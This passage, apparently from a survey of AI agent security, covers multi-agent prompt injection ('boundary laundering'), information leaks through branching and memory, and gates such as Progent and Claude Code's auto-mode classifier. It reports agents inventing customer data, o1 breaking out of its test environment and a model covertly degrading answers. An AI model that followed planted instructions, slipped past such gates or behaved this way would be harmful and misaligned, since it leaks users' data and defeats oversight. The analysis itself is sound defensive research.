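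Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a request to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants. The orchestrator got the records from a database agent, summarised them and put the summary into a request to a notification agent, which could send both Slack messages and emails. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent both followed their plans. But the notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

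The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents that has at least one untrusted data source and lets users request ordinary combinations of tool calls. Multi-CaMeL prevents it by splitting each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With Multi-CaMeL, none of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a program runs, but it cannot add a branch.

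The database agent could not send anything, and the notification agent could not read the database. Each had only the permissions it needed, following the security principle of least privilege. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that this principle is too weak for agents because they can combine their permissions. Least autonomy instead limits what an agent can do together with all the agents it can influence.

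Parisel measures how far apart two actions are in a company's structure with

*d* = *F* × 2^(−(2*D*+1)),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit of the company that contains both, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering are both part of operations, at depth 1, so sensitive actions in the two have a distance of 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Operations and corporate have only the whole company in common, at depth 0, which gives 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88. With a limit of 0.5, no agent may both write audit evidence in operations and read legal files in corporate, even if its job seems to need both.

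The theory then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the second reads something the first can write, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their permissions are far enough apart to matter. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent exceeds the distance limit, counting its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.
- The company has explicitly approved every arrow.
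- No chain of arrows connects an agent that can approve access with one that can use it, or brings together areas that the company wants to keep separate.

This method is for reviewing a design before use, and Parisel has tested it only on an invented company. The formula gives an agent with no permissions of its own a distance of zero from every other agent, so an orchestrator that only delegates has no arrows at any threshold above zero. In the Slack attack, the review would therefore miss the path from the database agent to the notification agent unless an engineer had listed those two as able to communicate directly.

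### What still leaks

Researchers have mostly argued informally that designs like CaMeL are secure. Dongol instead defines security mathematically, proves results about 25 small example agents, and uses the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to verify every step. The definition compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same gate but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it beyond what they could learn from the reference agent.

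Comparing the assistant with a reference agent avoids counting intended disclosures as leaks. Suppose an assistant is meant to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who emails "send your calendar" gets only what they could have gotten by requesting a meeting, so this isn't a leak. It is a leak if an email gets the assistant to include a password reset code, because no request would make the reference agent send one.

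The plain dual-LLM pattern fails this test. In Dongol's example, the plan reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, has the quarantined model write a reply using both, and sends the reply. The attacker's email cannot cause any new tool call, but it can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends.

Tags like CaMeL's stop this leak. The reply was computed from private notes, so the gate blocks it. The gate also blocks the harmless reply that an unmanipulated quarantined model would have written, because that reply has the same tags. A plan can still leak information by branching. Suppose it sends "1" when the quarantined model answers yes and "0" when it answers no. Both numbers are public constants and pass the check, but a manipulated answer can depend on the notes, which lets the attacker learn one bit about them. CaMeL has a stricter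 mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not yet analysed it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a related flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets *x* to 0, then changes it to 1 only if an untrusted answer is yes. When the answer is no, the program never changes *x*, so *x* can keep its trusted tag even though its value depends on the answer.

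Dongol also proves a version of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the gate permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, then every plan is secure under the definition. The proof assumes that each injected instruction leads to a single tool call, that neither the user's secrets nor the gate's responses affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the content of messages but not their timing.

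The withdrawal has to happen by the first untrusted read. If the gate acts later, even just before the agent reads a secret, the agent can still leak private data left in memory from an earlier session. Withdrawing by then does not affect an agent that only summarises email for its user, but an agent that must reply to the sender can no longer do its job. The definition does not count this as a loss, because the reference agent has the same gate.

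### Lockdown Mode and the Rule of Two

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts what ChatGPT can do by removing tools before a conversation starts, whether or not the model later reads anything suspicious. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations' accounts in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most users don't need it and aims it at people such as executives and security teams.

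An attacker can steal data by getting the model to visit a web address that contains it, which sends the data to the attacker's server with the request. When browsing in Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, and no request leaves OpenAI's network. The user may get out-of-date results or none. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off agent mode and deep research and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files or fetching images from the web. Willison (2026) welcomed the design.

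Lockdown Mode does not stop the model from reading malicious instructions. An uploaded file can still contain one and make the answer wrong. The setting doesn't cover network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it leaves control of connected apps to the administrator. OpenAI therefore says that data could still leak through those apps or through unforeseen combinations of features.

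Lockdown Mode also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged. Dongol analyses a 2024 attack called SpAIware, in which a document caused ChatGPT to store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT displayed an image whose web address contained the user's messages. Lockdown Mode's limits on images block this last step. But users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and an instruction already in memory could take effect there.

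Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to give an agent at most two of three properties in any one session: it reads untrusted text, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data. Lockdown Mode mostly removes the third property.

| Property given up | Email assistant | Another of Meta's examples |
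|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | Reads only messages from trusted senders | A coding agent that filters its sources by author |
| Access to private data | Runs in a test environment without any | A research agent whose browser is not logged in to anything |
| Acting on the outside world | Emails only trusted recipients, or has a person check each draft | A travel assistant that asks before every booking |

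The rule is easy to apply, but a developer has to apply it to the whole system. In the Slack attack, the database agent read untrusted text and had private data, while the notification agent could communicate. No single agent had more than two of the properties, but the system had all three. Memory causes a similar problem, because an instruction saved in an earlier session brings untrusted text into a later session that was supposed to have none.

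An agent can sometimes change which properties it has partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But many popular uses need all three properties at once, such as an assistant that reads any incoming email and answers from the user's files. In that case, Meta recommends that a person or some other reliable check approve the agent's actions. It acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background tasks because nobody is there to give it.

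## Checking an LLM agent's actions and choosing what happens after a refusal

When an agent needs all three properties in Meta's rule, something has to check its actions. The checker can be ordinary code that applies fixed rules to each tool call, or another language model that judges whether the call is acceptable. The designer must also decide what happens after a refusal. In a Simplex system, a verified controller takes over, whereas an LLM agent usually gets an error message and another try.

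### Gates that apply fixed rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language in which users can write rules for an agent. One of their examples concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before each transfer, the gate runs `is_to_family_member`, a function that someone has to write. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent pauses and the user decides. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or prompt the language model to re-evaluate its plan. In the last case, the next action again comes from the language model, which is the untrusted component.

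AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks every tool call that its policy doesn't allow. The policy lists the permitted calls, with conditions on their details, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". An omission from a Progent policy can therefore stop the agent from doing its job, whereas an omission from AgentSpec's rules can let it do something dangerous.

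The permissions an agent needs depend on its task. An agent needs permission to send email if it has to email Alice, but not if it only has to summarise unread messages. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each request and revise it as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy only allows the agent to search for that email. The agent finds that it has to post a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes permission to read email and post on Slack. An instruction planted in one of those messages might then lead the model to propose permission to email a stranger.

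To guard against this, Progent uses a solver to determine exactly whether each proposed policy would allow anything the current one blocks. If it wouldn't, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. An attacker who fools the policy-writing model therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions without approval. This guarantee covers only changes to the policy. The first policy may already allow too much, and whoever approves the changes may accept a bad one.

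Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No gate | 39.9% |
| First policy kept throughout | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the person had few to review. On a second benchmark, Progent with automatic approval reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

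*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong, and that Progent checks only tool calls. Progent doesn't stop an attack that only makes the agent's written answer false, or one that stays within the task's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices.

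Fixed rules can also block harmless work. With AgentSpec, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the coding tests, Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 programs that their rules flagged and allowed 58 that they judged harmless.

They had written these rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test set, so the results show that the language can express those dangers, but not that someone writing rules would have foreseen them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the coding rules after seeing a tenth of the scenarios, the rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the rest. For driving, where o1 saw no example scenarios, its rules prevented lawbreaking in five of eight cases.

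### Gates that are language models

Code can check whether a recipient is on a list of family members, but it is hard to write code that determines whether a request to "clean up old branches" authorises an agent to delete copies of the codebase that colleagues are using. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode that uses a language model to decide such questions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that applies fixed rules first. These rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes. Most other actions go to a classifier, which is itself a Claude model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. The agent therefore cannot argue to the classifier for a bad action, and text planted on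 a web page does not reach the classifier directly. But without the results, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The second rechecks only the calls that the first flagged, and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real and artificial cases.

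| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous calls missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block about 17, and the two stages together about one. Users would find 17 interruptions hard to tolerate, but adding the second stage means missing more than twice as many of the real dangerous calls. The two-stage miss rate of 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%.

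In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking the agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that a model's judgement should count as evidence about an action but never as permission for it. The proposal requires an action to pass several mandatory checks, and any check that fails or returns no result blocks it. Auto mode does not meet this standard, because the classifier's approval is enough to let an action proceed.

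The proposal mainly targets gates that add up risk scores and block an action when the total is too high. In one vendor's introductory example, the gate quarantines a message if its total reaches 0.6. A message judged 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if nothing else about it looks suspicious, so it gets through.

Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on 174 invented cases involving a coding agent. With weights and a threshold taken from a published example, adding scores let through 56 of the 63 actions that the gate should have blocked. With a threshold chosen afterwards, adding scores produced exactly the same decisions as the separate checks. A language model from another company then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks. Both approaches let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions, because none of the checks covered those problems.

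### What blocking does to the task

A gate that returns an error relies on the agent to find an acceptable alternative. *The Verifier Tax*, published in March 2026, examined how well two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B (about 20 billion parameters) and GLM-4-9B (about 9 billion), do this. In the τ-bench benchmark, they worked as customer service agents for an airline and an online shop, and another language model played the customers. The rules required the agents to check a customer's identity before changing anything, get explicit consent for irreversible transactions, and never invent data such as customer numbers.

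In a third of the study's 2,970 episodes, the agent worked without a gate. In another third, a verifier checked each action for general correctness, and in the rest, the verifier also had the company's rules. The agent received the reason for each rejection and could try again. An episode counted as a safe success if the agent completed the task correctly without breaking a rule.

| Model and company | Success without a gate | Safe success without a gate | Success with a verifier that had the rules | Safe success with that verifier |
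|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifiers intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but safe success was below 5% in every setting except one, where it was 5.3%. The agents with verifiers also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead the study calls the verifier tax.

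Safe success was just as rare without a verifier, and overall success hardly changed, so these figures don't show that the verifier prevented the agents from finishing their work. Safe success was rare because the agents nearly always broke a rule on the way to a correct result, most often by inventing data. In one episode without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted this as identification.

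A verifier would probably not have stopped that call, because its instructions were to approve any tool that searches for a customer. This helps explain how a verifier could intercept most of the actions it was meant to stop and still leave violations in nearly every episode. The study recommends adding a fixed rule that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier tool result.

The study also reports that agents seldom recovered after a block, with rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B at the airline to almost zero at the shop. But GPT-OSS-20B's result at the shop is based on only three rejections for breaking a safety rule. Across all episodes with a verifier, agents completed the task in 18.7% of episodes with a rejection but no tool error, and in 21.3% of episodes with neither a rejection nor a tool error. Agents failed most tasks even when nothing blocked them, so a low success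 rate after a block is weak evidence that the block did harm.

The study also did not test a strict gate. If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the system carried out the third one anyway, so the gate could not guarantee that a rejected action would be blocked. The system did this in only 28 episodes, and counting them as failures would have changed no success rate by more than 0.3 percentage points. The same model also served as both agent and verifier, so the two probably shared some blind spots.

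*Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of this evidence as "Very Low", the lowest of its four grades. The finding comes from a single unreplicated study on one benchmark, and according to the survey, further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The survey also summarises the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but this rate did not fall in any of the study's four pairings of model and company.

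Better checks can even help an agent finish its task. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn a company's written policy into code that checks the agent's work as it goes. If a check fails, the system sends the agent an explanation of what is wrong. After five failed corrections, the system returns no answer. They tested this with a 30-billion-parameter model on telephone-company tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

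| Checks | Tasks completed | Tokens compared with no checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 100% |
| Written from the policy | 42% | 117% |
| Plus checks based on earlier failures | 71% | 97% |
| Plus a list of the tool calls each request needs | 88% | 97% |

The results in the last two rows partly reflect help with the task, because a list of the necessary calls shows the agent what to do as well as what to avoid. The rise from 32% to 42% is therefore the better measure of the effect of enforcing the policy. On another benchmark, where the policy was vague, Bhat and colleagues found that the checks blocked too much and made the agent less helpful.

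Another way to avoid failed retries is to prevent the model from generating a forbidden tool call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted call instead, much as a safety filter replaces an unsafe action. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Stopping the agent

Some agents will run out of acceptable actions, so the designer needs a fallback. Stopping the agent is the fallback most like a verified controller. A few lines of code can stop an agent regardless of its model, and AgentSpec and Progent both offer this option.

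Unlike a Simplex gate, a gate that checks each tool call against a rule does not make sure that the fallback will still work after the call. It might let an agent cancel a customer's flight and then refuse the replacement booking, so that stopping leaves the customer without a seat. To prevent this, the gate would have to refuse the cancellation until the agent had booked the replacement.

Stopping an agent works better when someone else can finish the task. In one airline episode from *The Verifier Tax*, a customer wanted a refund on a ticket that was too old to qualify. The verifier blocked the refund, and the agent explained the rule and transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark counted this as a success.

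### Asking a person

A person can understand a situation that no rule covers, and an approval step is easy to build. But people become less careful as the number of requests grows, and engineers can show that a verified controller will respond the same way every time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the experiment measured. In each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

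The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Only six of the commands the testers stopped got past the classifier. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person's approval would therefore have improved safety very little in this experiment, while interrupting the user at every request.

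Anthropic designed the classifier, sells the product and ran the comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in many of the 52 real cases that Anthropic used earlier, the right decision depended on what the user had meant. The classifier missed 11% of the commands in the experiment and 17% of those real cases.

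Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Users seem to consider a few large decisions more carefully than hundreds of small ones. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions, though many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety. Frequent requests for approval also encourage people to turn off the checks, just as the developers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system feared pilots would turn that system off. Among Claude Code users, 62% have either used the mode that skips all permission checks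 or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

When the classifier refuses an action in auto mode, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In the experiment, the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands, while manual approval caught 13.6%, so the weaker check takes over just when the agent has repeatedly tried things it should not do. Users may be more alert after a series of blocks than the testers were, but the experiment did not test this.

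The person must also be available when needed, just as a Simplex fallback has to run on time. Zabolotnii requires the system to postpone the action or stop if no qualified reviewer can respond by the deadline, and never to treat silence as approval. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it likewise ends the process once it reaches the limit on blocked actions.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves. It designed the classifier to always refuse approval for a few actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, a user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

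### Handing over to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that looks like a Simplex design. Separate AI classifiers screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When they flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argues that this is far better for the user than a refusal.

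According to Anthropic, the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken handovers, so it does not measure how often the classifiers are wrong. The rate varies widely between users, because most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged making the classifiers stricter than ideal to release the model sooner, and promised to reduce the false positives.

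In a Simplex system, engineers verify both the rule for switching and the controller that takes over. Neither part is verified in Fable 5. Learned classifiers trigger the switch, and the evidence that they work comes from testing. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards across many requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks.

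The fallback, Opus 4.8, is less capable than Fable 5, but it is still a large language model and is not simple enough to verify. In Anthropic's tests, the model underlying Fable 5 showed about as much misaligned behaviour, such as deception, as Opus 4.8, so passing a request to Opus 4.8 is no reason to expect better behaviour.

The handover is meant instead to prevent misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack gets less from Opus 4.8 than from Fable 5, even though nobody has verified either model. The safety argument depends on how much harm a person could do with the weaker model's help, so it doesn't cover an agent's mistakes during legitimate work. If Fable 5 misunderstood an instruction and was about to delete a customer database, there would be no misuse for these classifiers to detect, and Opus 4.8 might make the same mistake.

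Fable 5 also had a restriction that users could not see. It would still answer requests about developing the most advanced AI models, such as designing the systems that train them, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of the answer by changing the prompt or adjusting the model itself. According to a passage of the model's safety documentation quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic did this to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

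Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports fierce objections from both critics of the company and AI safety experts who usually agree with it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

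Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though it found them overly sensitive. It mainly objected that Anthropic was misleading users, and asked why requests about AI research did not go through a classifier like the others. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Interconnects reported on 11 June that a classifier now handled these requests too. It praised the quick change but said this did not fully restore trust.

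A hidden fallback also makes a system harder to assure, because testers cannot tell whether a poor answer reflects the limits of the model's ability or a safeguard. An engineer who is told that a weaker model answered can check the answer more carefully or ask elsewhere. Without that notice, the engineer may build on a deliberately weakened answer, believing it is the best the model can do.

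## Systems that predict or advise but do not act

A developer who cannot find a good fallback for an agent can remove its ability to act, leaving a system that only predicts or advises. The developer can then argue that the system is safe without relying on a check that blocks unsafe actions, because the system takes no actions. Since at least 2012, people have debated whether this would keep a very capable AI safe and whether anyone would accept such a limited system.

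### The case for tool AI

In 2012 the Singularity Institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that would be good for people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that such an AI might not need goals at all. Google Maps plans routes far better than a person can, but it only scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore.

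Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action with its likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action.

The argument relies on programmers being able to separate calculation from execution, as they can in nearly all existing software. It also relies on the premise that a program with no instruction to maximise anything in the world has no reason to deceive its user, though it may still misunderstand a question. Some people objected that a tool would have to gather data itself to score its options well. Karnofsky replied that it could take its data as given and openly recommend collecting more.

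Advising and acting are easy to separate in language models. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or, once someone connects it to software tools, work as an agent. But this also makes it easy to undo a restriction to advice, since a user can reconnect the tools with a few lines of code.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Because o1 had software to work with, the case shows that a model with tools may take steps nobody planned, but it is weaker evidence about a model that can only return text.

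### Advice that people cannot check

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disputed the premise about deception. He argued that to follow the instruction "show the user the plan", a program needs a precise rule for choosing among the many ways to present it. If the rule favours good outcomes, a false explanation may score best because it gets the user to do the right thing.

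A rule that favours accurate beliefs can go wrong too. In an example Yudkowsky takes from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and ends their life. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

People may also be unable to judge the answer. If a program outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, nobody can confirm the prediction by reading the sequence. People can test the protein in a laboratory, but doing so already means acting on the advice.

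These problems depend on how much the program can express. A system that only answers whether a file is an invoice has little room to manipulate anyone, however capable it is. Yudkowsky was discussing a system that invents plans and explains them. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may be to have the AI itself pursue the goal, since it is one of its owner's most effective resources, and a user who follows that plan turns the tool into an agent.

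Karnofsky expected advanced AI to run as a tool because most software does. Yudkowsky answered that most software acts without a person's approval. For example, computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and factory robots move on their own, because asking a person would take more effort than the advice is worth.

### Why agents might win

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since expanded) that agents have an advantage over tool AIs both in use and in learning.

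The person who reviews the program's advice becomes the bottleneck. If the program and the reviewer each take half an hour, no decision will take less than half an hour, however fast the program becomes. The reviewer may also stop improving the decisions. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, the human partner contributed a lot at first, but Branwen writes that from around 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

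A system that chooses its own data needs less of it to learn. Suppose a part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. An experimenter who always tests the midpoint of the remaining range finds the limit to within one degree in ten tests, while one who tests random temperatures would typically need thousands. Branwen's main example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

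Branwen also calls it trivial to prove that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. The proof assumes that the agent learns when not to act, and it compares only performance. An agent's ability to take actions beyond answering makes it harder to assure, because an engineer has to show that each of those actions is safe.

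The advantage in learning mostly concerns training, so a developer can sometimes keep it without deploying an agent. For example, a Go program can learn from millions of simulated games and then only recommend moves to a person. This is harder for tasks that nobody can simulate well. The argument about speed applies to deployment, and the fact that most Claude Code users have switched off some permission requests supports it.

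Branwen later noted that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well. A system can therefore learn agent-like behaviour from human writing even if nobody trains it to act. This complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needs a single general agent. Drexler expected very capable AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, including services that develop new services. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for instance, finishes its task when it returns the translated text. Drexler argued that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond that of such a collection,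 and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

Drexler also proposed a way for a system to give advice without an incentive to manipulate. Suppose a plan would save a client £100,000. The client has a 20% chance of adopting it after a plain description and a 90% chance after an alarming one. If the adviser's score is the expected saving, the plain description scores £20,000 and the alarming one £90,000. If the score is the saving *given that the client adopts the plan*, both score £100,000, so the adviser gains nothing by alarming the client. This removes one of the incentives that worried Yudkowsky, though the system still needs some rule for choosing its words. Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

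Drexler's predictions have proved partly right. People use AI for many bounded tasks, but one general model often performs all of them, and the same model can run as an open-ended agent. Drexler also predicted that AI would automate AI research. Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, wrote in 2026 that leading companies want their current models to design the next ones as soon as possible. Those models are not the narrow services Drexler had in mind, though he did list the risk that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to develop.

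### Fixed workflows and agents in software repair

A developer can use a language model for a long task without letting it choose the steps. In *Agentless* (2024), Xia, Deng and colleagues tested this on software repair. Their program always asks the model first which files and lines need to change, then for several candidate fixes, and then runs tests and picks one. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real problems from Python projects, it fixed 96 (32%) at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. No open-source agent did better at the time.

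A year later the comparison was less clear. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports that one model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked problems, in a fixed workflow. After further training it solved 48.6% as an agent. However, the workflow chose among many candidate fixes, while the agent made a single attempt. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, working as an agent, solved 80.9% of the same set. The models differ, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the workflow, but the best results by then came from agents.

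CaMeL also fixes the steps in advance. In tests that compared the same models with and without it, the two strongest models lost far less performance than GPT-4.1. A fixed workflow therefore reduces performance least when someone can foresee the steps or the model is good at foreseeing them.

The Agentless workflow is easier to assure because an engineer can read the list of steps, but the model's output remains unverified. A candidate fix is a program, so Agentless needs a secure place to run it, and someone must still decide whether to install it.

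### Scientist AI: what people say and what is true

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that taking away a model's tools is not enough. Current models learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers that people approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both stages can produce goals nobody intended. Imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation. Training on approval rewards answers for their effect on the reader, and flattery is a familiar result. This is close to the problem Yudkowsky described.

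Their alternative, Scientist AI, is a predictor designed to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it. Most text enters the training data as a record that somebody said something, such as "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter as facts. Whenever the predictor has to explain why somebody claimed X, training makes it consider the possibility that they claimed X because it is true.

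Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. There is a 95% chance that its maker will advertise it as effective whether or not it works, so the advertisement leaves the estimate at 50%. An independent trial has an 80% chance of reporting success if the drug works and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so a successful trial raises the estimate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. A system that only imitated text would learn that people say the drug works, whereas Scientist AI would learn why they say it, and a user could ask it whether the drug works.

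A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question. The predictor assigns each statement a probability and averages over the results. The user can inspect these statements along with the answer.

Bengio and colleagues specify what the data processing must achieve but don't provide a finished method. The processing has to be reliable because the predictor treats every recorded fact as certain, so a fraudulent measurement recorded as a fact would do more damage than one recorded as somebody's claim. History, psychology and politics have few direct measurements, so the predictor must carry over the distinction between facts and claims from other fields. The paper treats its ability to do so as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations.

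### Training that ignores consequences

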